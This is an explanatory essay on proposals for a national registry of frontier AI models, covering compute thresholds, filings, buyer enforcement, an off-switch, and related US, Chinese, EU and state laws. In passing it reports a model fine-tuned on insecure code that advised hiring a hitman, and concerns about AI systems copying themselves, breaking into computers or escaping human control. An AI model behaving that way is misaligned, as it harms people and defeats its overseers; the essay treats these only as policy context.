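# The case for a national registry of frontier AI models

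## The 2023 proposal and the argument for it

A national registry of frontier AI models is a proposed government database in which companies would have to record their most capable AI models before anyone could lawfully use them. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) proposed it in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, an essay published on 12 July by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, what they had built, but they would not have to meet a safety standard or wait for approval.

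The essay appeared four months after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the language model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI briefly described its general method but withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. The White House called in the heads of the AI companies, Congress debated its options and the G7 governments consulted one another, but in the view of Hadfield and colleagues, policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose about the models.

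### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. (Hadfield and colleagues used the term "large AI model" for the same thing.) Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the network does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) noted, for example, that the developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 but no longer disclosed the figure a year later. Compute is a useful measure because performance tends to improve with it in a regular way. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from small models trained with at most a thousandth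 of its compute. But it also wrote that certain capabilities remain hard to predict, and much of the case for a registry depends on that difficulty.

Registration is a legal duty to tell a government agency about something. Founders who set up a company, for example, file its details and name an agent who can accept legal papers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone with a claim against the company can then start a lawsuit. The registry office does not evaluate the business plan. Licensing is stricter because the law forbids the activity until an agency has reviewed and approved the applicant, as it does with lawyers and hospitals. Public disclosure requires a company to give information to everyone, as a food maker does with a nutrition label.

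*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which Cuéllar co-wrote, compares these tools at length. It likens registration to ticking a box but warns that the tools overlap in practice. Some registries publish the information they collect. Some agencies register only applicants they have approved, which effectively makes registration a form of licensing.

### The three rules

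Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to start by setting up national registries for models above a threshold of size and capability, which they placed slightly above GPT-4. Size could mean the number of parameters or the training compute.

Developers above the threshold would be legally required to describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry. They would not have to hand over the model or the data files, and the registry would have to keep the descriptions confidential and protect them from hackers. A developer who filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face substantial penalties, including at least deregistration.

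Finally, the law would forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so it would bind customers as well as developers. This ban makes the rest of the scheme enforceable. It is also the part of the plan closest to licensing, since a company that loses its registration loses its market. The plan still falls short of licensing because the agency would have no standard for rejecting an honest and complete filing. If legislators later added one, they would have a licensing system without having to build anything new.

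The authors suggested that a secure office inside an existing US department could run the registry at first. They named Commerce, which handles technology standards and export controls; Energy, which they described as monitoring AI safety; and Homeland Security, which is responsible for critical infrastructure. They also thought that existing federal law on export controls and sensitive information "may allow initial progress" without a new statute, though they cited no particular provision. They were probably wise to say "may", because while an agency might well find authority in such laws to ask developers questions, it is harder to see where it would find the power to bar the public from using a model whose developer had not answered.

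The natural comparison in 2023 was the European Union's draft AI Act. Two committees of the European Parliament agreed a text on 11 May, summarised by the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2023), and the full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June (European Parliament, 2024). The committees' text would have required providers of foundation models (broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks) to register them in an EU-wide database before release. Providers would also have had to show that they had reduced foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, examine their data for bias, reach "appropriate levels" of performance and cybersecurity, and write extensive technical documentation.

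Hadfield and colleagues' proposal differed from the draft in two ways. Their database would not be public, unlike the European one, because they thought some protection for commercial details encourages innovation. Registration would also not necessarily bring any other substantive duty "at this point", since existing laws already prohibit many of the most troubling uses. They did not promise that the registry would stay this light, and they called registration a foundation for licensing wherever policymakers come to want it, for instance for models that help to manage a power grid.

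The authors' affiliations are also relevant. Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto and now at Johns Hopkins, had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018, which the essay's biographical note disclosed. OpenAI would have been an early candidate for registration, once it had a successor to GPT-4. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment. He became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, and in August Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that the company, which develops the Claude models, had named him its first chief global affairs officer. O'Reilly heads the technology publisher O'Reilly Media. These ties don't refute the argument, which would put a new duty on the same AI companies. Large developers can accept a light, confidential registry,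 although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for stricter regulation, in the form of licensing, two months before the essay appeared.

### The argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the main argument of Hadfield and colleagues is this:

1. The important facts about frontier models sit inside the companies that build them.
2. It is not democratically legitimate to leave them there.
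3. Governments need those facts to write well-aimed rules.
4. Registration is the cheapest way to get them.
5. So governments should start with registration, before they settle which other rules they want.

In July 2023, the facts about frontier models were held inside the companies, and that has not changed much. Wan and colleagues score developers on a hundred indicators of public transparency. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may reflect changes in measurement, because the team rewrote its indicators in 2025 and had to gather the information itself for six of the thirteen companies. The index also covers only what companies publish, and a company can share unpublished information with a government in confidence. But AI21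 Labs did stop disclosing a compute figure, and where nothing obliges a company to disclose, officials may have only the public record. Hadfield and colleagues added that companies can only guess what their rivals are building. A registry would give officials a picture of the whole frontier that no single developer has.

The premise about democracy rests on the size of the decisions involved. The authors argued that a whole society should decide how fast the technology spreads, how much disruption is acceptable and which tests should come before release, and that corporate executives, however well-intentioned, are legally bound to serve their shareholders. One can accept this argument and still prefer a different remedy. If the problem is that a few companies know things that citizens ought to know, public disclosure addresses it more directly than a confidential government registry does.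 The authors wanted confidentiality to protect trade secrets, a reason unrelated to democracy, and they left room for governments to require some publication later.

Hadfield and her co-authors made a stronger case that lawmakers need evidence. It was unclear in 2023 what the models could do or enable people to do, and they expected the models to become "systemically important", a term from financial regulation for institutions whose failure would damage the whole economy. Legislators who do not know what is coming tend to write rules that are too broad, or to write none. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, later explained that officials would use the information to monitor the technology, identify which models a given rule applies to, classify models so that new rules can be narrower, and build technical skill in the civil service. Part of the benefit requires no new rules, because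 officials who know who is developing which model can better enforce existing export controls and weapons laws.

The claim about cost has the weakest support. Hadfield and colleagues called the process simple and noted that corporations, securities dealers, companies that handle nuclear materials and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens all register. They didn't estimate what a model registry would cost the government or developers. Registration requirements also vary widely across these cases. A company files a short form, while a US laboratory that handles the most dangerous pathogens must, according to McKernon and colleagues, list who has access to them, explain its security measures, and accept inspections and background checks on key staff. The 2023 proposal is much closer to the company's form, and the claim that it would be cheap depends on the requirements staying that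 light.

Hadfield and colleagues also argued that most people who comply with a registration rule will mean no harm, so a refusal to register helps identify those who may deserve attention from law enforcement. This could be true even if officials learned nothing useful from the filings. But a registry does not by itself reveal who is missing from it, so someone who trains a model in secret remains hidden until an informant, a customer or a supplier of computing power exposes them. Their failure to register is then a clear offence, which gives officials a reason to investigate before anyone has proved harm. The rule would also catch some people who did not know about it or found the paperwork too much, though there can have been few of them in 2023 because the threshold was above GPT-4.

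### Legibility

Hadfield (2026) gives the fullest later statement of the case in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, forthcoming in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper is about legal infrastructure, her term for the rules and institutions through which a state produces and applies its other rules. She argues that most debate about AI concerns which limits to impose and overlooks whether the state has what it needs to impose any. Registration is her leading example. She uses the political scientist James Scott's term "legibility" for how far a state can see and identify what it governs, and sums up the 2023 proposal as "you can't regulate what you can't see".

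Hadfield sets the proposal in a long history of registration. Early states mapped plots of land and recorded who owed tax on them. The Qin dynasty in China began to impose surnames in the fourth century BC, and European states did the same much later. Rulers chartered guilds and trading companies, which kept lists of their members and owners. Modern governments also register products, including cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings. Hadfield finds it striking that the United States has no registration regime specifically for AI, while China has them for algorithms and chatbots.

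The history makes it plausible that states register things before they regulate them well, but it also raises concerns about what registration is for. By Hadfield's own account, the guild system controlled entry to a trade and divided wealth among its members and the ruler. Critics of AI regulation fear a similar result from rules that established companies can meet but newcomers cannot. Scott was also skeptical of legibility, as the subtitle of his book, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, suggests.

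Governments could keep track of earlier AI systems more easily. Hadfield notes that a bank's credit model or a hospital's tumour classifier did one task and belonged to an organisation that regulators already knew. General-purpose models are different, partly because people can build almost anything on top of them. If a government regulates only those uses, the underlying models stay unregulated. Hadfield compares AI to electricity, where governments regulate the supply as well as the appliances.

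No one has a good understanding of why the models behave as they do, either. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on examples of insecure computer code. The model then produced insecure code, but it also advised hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse.

Secrecy makes both problems worse. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against published science, and inventors must explain how their inventions work to patent them. But companies keep the methods behind frontier models as trade secrets, and Hadfield puts the cost of training one at tens of millions of dollars, which is too much for a university laboratory to reproduce it.

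A registry can only give the government what developers already know, so if developers do not understand their own models, their filings will not enlighten the government either. Hadfield answers that registration would have other benefits. Officials who read every developer's filings would gain expertise and could start to judge effects across the whole economy, and companies would have to keep track of what they know in order to file. That seems right, but it does not establish her claim that registration is "what we need to thoughtfully resolve those debates" about risk. The debates she has in mind divide Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who think AI could threaten humanity's existence, from Yann LeCun, who finds the idea ridiculous. The three shared computing's highest prize for the same line of work, and their disagreement is probably not due to a lack of the information a registry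 would collect, such as parameter counts.

Legibility also explains where the threshold lies. Hadfield writes that it was meant to mark the limit of the state's knowledge, not the point where risk begins. By July 2023 people outside OpenAI had used GPT-4 for four months and had some idea of what it could do, even if they did not know how OpenAI had made it. They knew nothing about its successor. Officials do not know in advance which models are dangerous, so they could not base a threshold on danger. To base one on knowledge, they need only a rough sense of what is already familiar, and Hadfield expected governments to move the threshold as the technology developed. The registry might therefore include harmless models and miss harmful ones below the threshold.

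This reading simplifies the original somewhat. In 2023 the authors justified the threshold by the "dramatic shift in capabilities" in GPT-4, and they began with worries about biological and chemical weapons. Guha and colleagues therefore place the essay among proposals whose supporters think advanced models may create dire risks. The choice of reading affects how one would judge a registry in operation. If its purpose is to catch dangerous models, it fails whenever a dangerous model is too small to register. If its purpose is to show the government what is new, missing such a model is a failure only when the model can do something officials had not already seen in models of its size.

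## How the registry would work

The 2023 essay left the practical details open, including the exact threshold and how customers would check a model. A 2024 report by McKernon and colleagues supplied most of them. Hadfield co-wrote the report, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is the closest thing the proposal has to a detailed plan. The rules are easiest to follow using an imaginary model as an example.

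### Which models must register

A developer would have to register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It learned from at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the words or parts of words into which developers cut their text.
- It runs with at least 10¹² active parameters. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and those are the active ones.)
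- Its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, and either the training data came mainly from a high-risk field or the model has demonstrably made dangerous work in such a field easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biology, cybersecurity, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

McKernon and colleagues offered these numbers as examples and chose them to exclude every model deployed before January 2024. The compute threshold is further above GPT-4 than the 2023 essay's phrase "slightly above" suggests. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the threshold is nearly five times that.

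A common approximation gives a model's training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from how a network learns. For each token, the computer first runs the network forwards, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model doesn't meet the first three thresholds, so the company can release it without telling the government, unless the model specializes in a dangerous area. If the company used 10% more tokens, training would take about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company would have to register.

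The threshold is less sharp than this suggests. The total includes later retraining and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), so the smaller model would cross the threshold after another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4% of what it had already used. The registry would also accept compute figures within 10% of the true value, so a company that had used 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP could report 9.6 × 10²⁵. McKernon and colleagues do not say whether the tolerance applies to the decision to register as well as to the entry, though it probably shouldn't.

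The thresholds for data and size cover models with an unusual ratio of training data to parameters. Training a small model with 5 × 10¹⁰ active parameters on 10¹⁴ tokens would use only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its developer would have to register the model because of the amount of data.

### How many models that would be

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) put the publicly known count at "only a handful" in May, though he relied on Epoch's data from the year before. The largest training run known to Epoch, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5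 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released this year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figure includes training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, so it is comparable with the registry's threshold. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

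Better training methods explain part of this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find more efficient methods before committing to a long training run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any model before it, but did not seem much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

McKernon and colleagues had allowed for this. They noted that the compute needed to reach a given standard was halving every eight or nine months, and they wanted governments to keep adjusting the thresholds. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2024 would take roughly 10²⁵ in December 2026. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their threshold to 10²⁵, almost exactly the same correction. The registry would then cover more models, since Epoch AI had already identified 33 publicly disclosed models above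 10²⁵ FLOP by the middle of 2025.

Without such a correction, the registry might rely mainly on the fourth threshold to identify models. Sexton reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because these were so effective at attacking and defending computer systems. A developer would have to register a model like that even if it had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But someone would have to decide whether a model had demonstrated such an ability, and McKernon and colleagues considered the capability tests of 2024 inadequate for the purpose. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP in 2025, so the pool of candidates is large.

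The fourth threshold also makes it doubtful that the numbers exclude every model from before 2024. Training GPT-4 took about two hundred times 10²³ FLOP. McKernon and colleagues also cite an article about ChatGPT's skill at writing malware as one of their sources on the risk of easier cyberattacks.

### New versions

Companies keep changing their models after release. GPT-3 was a set of eight models when OpenAI published it in 2020, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. A full filing for each would create too much paperwork for both the company and the registry. The registry would therefore let developers group similar models into a family, much as the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer register several strengths of the same medicine together.

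The family's entry gives the highest figures for size, compute and data among its versions. A later version needs a full new entry only if it exceeds one of these maximums by about 20%. For the imaginary model, that means more than 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 4.8 × 10¹¹ active parameters or 5.3 × 10¹³ tokens. Below those figures, the company only has to report the new version's name. McKernon and colleagues would also require a full entry after a similar jump on a test of dangerous abilities, such as generating deepfakes or helping with cyberattacks, but they acknowledged that no reliable tests existed.

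Read literally, the rule allows a company to double a model's compute without filing a new full entry, for example by releasing four new versions that each use 19% more than the last. Officials might notice, because the company would still have to keep the family's entry up to date, but measuring the 20% from the last full entry would be safer.

Families also have a time limit, because better methods can make a new model far more capable than an old one of the same size. The report says that a model deployed more than two years after the first registration must start a new family, but elsewhere it gives three years as an example of when a version would need a complete entry.

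A company might register all its models as one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, all versions in a family would have to meet the same security requirements and be equally open to the public. If a later law imposed a duty on the most capable version, every other version would have to meet it too. A company would therefore do better to register a small, harmless model as a separate family.

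### What the developer files, and when

The full entry for the imaginary model would contain roughly the following.

| Subject | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact |
| Model | Names of the family and version, deployment date, main uses in a few plain sentences |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can obtain the parameters, training data or code |
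| Size | Total parameters, within 10%, and active parameters (here 4 × 10¹¹) |
| Compute | All training, including fine-tuning, within 10% (1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
| Data | Number of tokens, within 5% (4.4 × 10¹³), and types, such as text, images or genetic data |
| Architecture | The general design and any major innovations, without enough detail to copy it |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and the name of any cloud provider |
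| Security | How the company protects the parameters, data and code |
| Tests | The kinds of tests it ran, its methods and the results |
| Monitoring | What it watches for after release, what triggers a response and when it informs the government |

The three versions of the proposal differ on how much companies would have to disclose about training data. The 2023 essay asked for a description of it. The 2024 report's detailed recommendations do not initially require companies to disclose where the data came from or who holds the copyright, although its summary lists provenance among the contents of an entry. Companies guard this information because rivals could use it and copyright holders could sue over it. Hadfield's 2026 paper goes further than the 2024 report, which she co-wrote, and asks for the nature and sources of the data.

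McKernon and colleagues left the location of the hardware out of their proposed registry because they did not entirely trust governments to keep it secret. They cited the 2015 hack of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records, and a break-in by a nun and two pacifists at a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium.

The company must report every test it ran, but it need not run any. The law should require a test only if it can show that a model is safe, and McKernon and colleagues thought no existing test could. One person can adapt GPT-4 to write essays while another tries to get instructions for a biological weapon from it, and no short list of tests covers the whole range of uses. If a model passed an official but insensitive test, the public might have false confidence in it. McKernon and colleagues would make tests compulsory once better ones exist. Until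 then, the rule slightly favours companies that do not look for problems, since a developer who tests thoroughly has more problems to report. Officials would at least see that a company had left the testing section blank and could ask why.

The entry is due before public deployment, meaning before the public can use the model online or download it. Other industries often have to register products earlier. A US drug company must file before clinical trials begin, and a pesticide maker must file before manufacture. McKernon and colleagues chose the later date because a developer cannot report the final compute or test results of an unfinished model, and because companies train many models they never release. They acknowledged that a model could do harm before release, for example if thieves stole it, and thought governments should eventually see models during development.

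That choice now has a bigger drawback. In December 2026 Anthropic published data on three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. None of the three would have to be registered yet, so a government relying on the registry alone would judge the frontier by older models than those the company has internally.

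After registration, the company would confirm or update its entry twice a year. The authors considered quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department was proposing at the time, but thought these reports would add work without providing much useful information.

### How buyers enforce it

Most of the pressure to register would come from business customers. The registry would give each registered model a unique identifier and run a public website that showed only whether a particular developer had registered a particular model. Before building a product on a model, a business would look it up there or check its digital certificate, which would work like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

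A business that used an unregistered model that met the criteria would be fined in proportion to its use and, for a large organisation, its turnover. The developer would also be fined, either a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed sum for each day of delay. Turnover matters because small academic teams and very rich companies both release models, and any single sum large enough to deter the companies would ruin the academic teams. McKernon and colleagues did not propose a percentage, but they pointed to the EU's data protection law, which allows up to 4%. They expected the loss of customers to matter more than the fines.

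Employers and banks already make checks of this kind. US employers must verify that the people they hire may work in the country. Banks must confirm who their customers are, what they do and where their money comes from, which is much more work than looking up a model. Such checks give the state many inspectors it doesn't have to pay. Hadfield adds that they would also reach foreign developers, who would have to register if they wanted customers in the country.

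Every worker needs permission to work, so an employer who finds no record knows something is wrong. But only AI models above a threshold need to be registered. A customer who looks up the imaginary model and finds nothing cannot tell whether it is the lawful version with 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP or the unlawful one with 1.06 × 10²⁶, because companies usually keep such figures secret. McKernon and colleagues expected large customers to demand a contractual guarantee that a model was either registered or exempt. That should work for a phone manufacturer with a legal department, but a small firm would have to take the developer's word. The registry could help by also listing models that their developers have declared exempt.

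The proposed duty on users has narrowed over time. The ban that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 covered individuals and governments as well as companies. The 2024 report still allowed small fines for individuals but called prosecuting every member of the public a poor use of resources, and suggested giving users six to twelve months to learn the rules. Hadfield's 2026 paper refers to penalties for commercial purchasers.

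Apart from the public lookup, only approved officials could see the entries, because criminals could learn from test results how to misuse a model and competitors could benefit from design details. McKernon and colleagues also saw it as an advantage that a private registry would attract less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies. They wanted a government agency to run the registry itself, with little outsourcing, so that civil servants would learn from the filings.

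### The off-switch

A customer who checks a model's registration only once will not notice if the government later suspends it. Hadfield therefore proposes that buyers verify registration continuously, potentially each time their software sends a request to the model. This would make registration an "off-switch" for the model.

Suppose the imaginary model is in use at thousands of businesses when a rival developer tells the registry that its own model has a dangerous ability. Officials check the other filings, find that nobody has tested the imaginary model for that ability, and suspend its registration. At the next check, each customer's software detects that the registration is no longer valid, and the customer must stop using the model or face a penalty. The officials do not need to access the developer's computers or contact the customers one by one.

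The 2023 version used deregistration as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings. The 2024 report relied on fines and lost sales, and mentioned mandatory off-switches only as a measure later laws might add. Under the 2026 version, even a developer that has filed honestly and completely can lose its registration because officials have become worried about the model. This raises the question of whether the system is still registration or a form of licensing.

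Hadfield does not specify the engineering details. A check at every call would make every product that uses a registered model depend on a government database. If the database failed, either those products would stop working or the check would have to let everyone through. An hourly or daily check would be less fragile and still take effect quickly.

The switch would also work less well for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a company can run them on its own machines without sending calls to the developer. Hadfield says the risks should determine whether the law requires a check when a company uses such a model purely for its own business. She considers the question less pressing for now because open-weight models are considerably smaller than GPT-4, but that is no longer true in terms of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model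 that Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly twice as much as GPT-4. It would still fall below the compute threshold in the 2024 report, but a threshold slightly above GPT-4, as in the 2023 essay, might well include it.

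## The Science paper's wider demands and what governments have adopted

Ten months after the 2023 essay appeared, Hadfield co-authored a much stricter plan for governing AI, which covers registration in part of one sentence. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* on 20 May, says regulators should require the registration of key information on frontier systems and their data sets "throughout their life cycle". Its 25 authors include the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They thought that AI might surpass people in many critical fields within this decade or the next, and that people could irreversibly lose control of systems pursuing goals nobody intended.

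*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an earlier version posted in October 2023, listed only "model registration", with no mention of data sets or the life cycle. It also proposed giving regulators access to advanced systems before deployment, whereas the *Science* version proposes giving outside auditors access from the start of development. Both changes bring the government in earlier. The final version criticises recent policies for stopping at test results that companies report shortly before release.

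Registration throughout the life cycle would cover a model during training and after release. It would therefore include internal models, such as the three Anthropic disclosed in December 2026, that the 2024 registry design would miss. Early entries would have to be provisional, a difficulty Bengio and colleagues don't discuss. They also don't say what counts as key information or whether the register would be confidential.

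### Registration as one part of stricter oversight

The same sentence in *Science* also calls for whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. These measures would help officials find developers who secretly train a model and never register it.

Auditors could discover things about a model that its developer does not know and so could not include in a filing. Bengio and colleagues would give outside auditors "white-box" access to a model's internal workings and let them train it further to see what abilities emerge. The auditors would check whether the model could, for example, copy itself, break into computer systems or help people make pandemic pathogens.

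Tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but even good auditors can't reliably rule one out, because it may appear in a slightly different setting or after more training. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that governments can build enough expertise quickly. They conclude that the developer should have to prove that its plans keep the risks acceptable. It would write a safety case, a structured argument in which it identifies the hazards and gives evidence that the system will not cross certain limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already write safety cases.

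McKernon and colleagues started from the same weakness in the tests but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the law should not yet require any. Hadfield signed both papers. The two positions are compatible if tests stay voluntary for today's models and safety cases apply to more dangerous ones later, but neither group says at what point that change should happen. It is also hard to see what evidence in a safety case would satisfy a regulator about a very capable model if no test can rule out a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system is easier to show safe when its capabilities are limited. Requiring safety cases might therefore effectively ban the most capable systems until the science improves. Governments would then need what Bengio and colleagues call "extreme governance measures" to stop competing companies from neglecting safety.

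The paper says that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, restrict what those systems may do on their own, and halt their development or deployment if worrying abilities appear. It does not call for licensing every model now. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and would relax if progress slowed. Small, predictable models and low-risk academic work would stay free of undue bureaucracy.

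Registration serves a different purpose in the *Science* paper than in the 2023 essay. Under the essay's proposal, officials would read the filings and then work out which rules they needed. Bengio and colleagues already had most of the rules in mind, and wanted the information so that governments could spot risks and act on them. Hadfield's signing both was consistent, since the essay called registration a foundation for later licensing. But the *Science* paper offers little reassurance to someone who supports a registry because it is light regulation.

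She signed both, so the paper also isn't independent support for the essay's idea. The paper calls itself a "consensus paper", but that can only mean agreement among its 25 authors, because its abstract says that researchers lack a consensus on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The paper is short and gives registration half a sentence, so it offers no evidence that registration works.

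Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) took the stricter position in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same month as the essay. They argued that governments need at least three "building blocks": a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. A regulator with power to punish violations might be enough to ensure compliance, they wrote, or the government might have to license deployment and perhaps development. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

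Hadfield was one of them too, so in a single month she co-wrote an essay calling for registration first and a paper arguing that it was insufficient by itself. A note in the paper says that authorship does not imply endorsing every claim, so the paper doesn't show what she thought of licensing. It defines frontier models as those that could have abilities that severely threaten public safety, whereas Hadfield later said that the essay's threshold marked the limit of what the state knew.

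### Laws that governments have adopted

No government has adopted all four main features of the 2023 proposal (identification of each model, confidential filing, a ban on unregistered use and no further duties), though the United States briefly had something close.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to describe their training activities, say who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and share the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. This supports the essay's suggestion that existing law might allow some progress, although the suggestion concerned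 other laws.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly and have companies disclose training runs planned for the next six months. The order was closer to the *Science* paper on timing and to the essay on everything else, except that it didn't ban anyone from using an unreported model. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. The government published little about what it had learned from the companies, so the episode provides more evidence about how fragile an executive order is than about whether filings are useful.

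China has the most experience with filings. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023 and require a security assessment as well as a filing. The regulator checks, among other things, how the model answers politically sensitive questions. In practice, the filing works as a license, because a company waits for the regulator to accept it before opening a chatbot to the public.

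China also comes closest to making customers enforce the system. Under a February 2024 technical standard, companies that build a service for the public on someone else's model are to choose one that its developer has already filed. By the end of that year, the regulator had counted 302 generative AI services that completed the process, so a government can evidently handle hundreds of filings. But the rules cover services open to the public, regardless of model size, and exclude models used only internally. They were also designed to control content, so we can't tell from them whether a light registry would help a government understand frontier AI.

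The European Union dropped the plan to put foundation models in its public database. Under the final AI Act, the database is for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer of a general-purpose model must instead notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training compute has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP, so the duty can begin before training ends. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the 2024 registry design. The Commission publishes a list of these models but must protect trade secrets. A developer that notifies the Commission must also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a model off the market, but customers have no duty to check whether the developer has notified the Commission.

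### The American states

California took a different approach, which Cuéllar helped to shape. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and sought advice from a group of experts led by Cuéllar and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and that the government collect reports of harmful incidents. It did not recommend a registry of models.

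California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on each new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest of these developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California therefore gets some of the information a registry would collect, mostly through public disclosure, but the law doesn't create a central entry for each model or ban the use of unregistered ones.

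*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi, Cuéllar and ten others, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards. The 2023 essay used much the same argument for registering models first and regulating them later. Cuéllar seems to be pursuing the same aim with a different policy.

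There is little evidence yet of how well the filings work, and the law doesn't require the emergency office to publish its first annual summary of incidents until 2027. *Trust but Verify* says California still has to get enough information about serious incidents to the government and build up its capacity to evaluate models.

New York and Illinois have followed California with laws of their own. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

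New York's law, the RAISE Act, appears to go further on registration. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. From 2027, large developers will apparently have to file a statement with that office, identifying themselves and their main owners, before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If so, Hadfield's observation that the United States has no registration regime specifically for AI will soon need qualifying. But New York would be registering companies rather than models, since the statement doesn't have to describe or even name the developer's models.

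| Law | Identifies each model | Confidential filing | Ban on unregistered use | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–25 | Yes, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No | Almost none |
| China | Public services and their algorithms | In part | Yes, for public services | Many |
| EU AI Act | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, but with a public list | No | Many |
| California | In published reports | For incidents and internal risks | No | Several |
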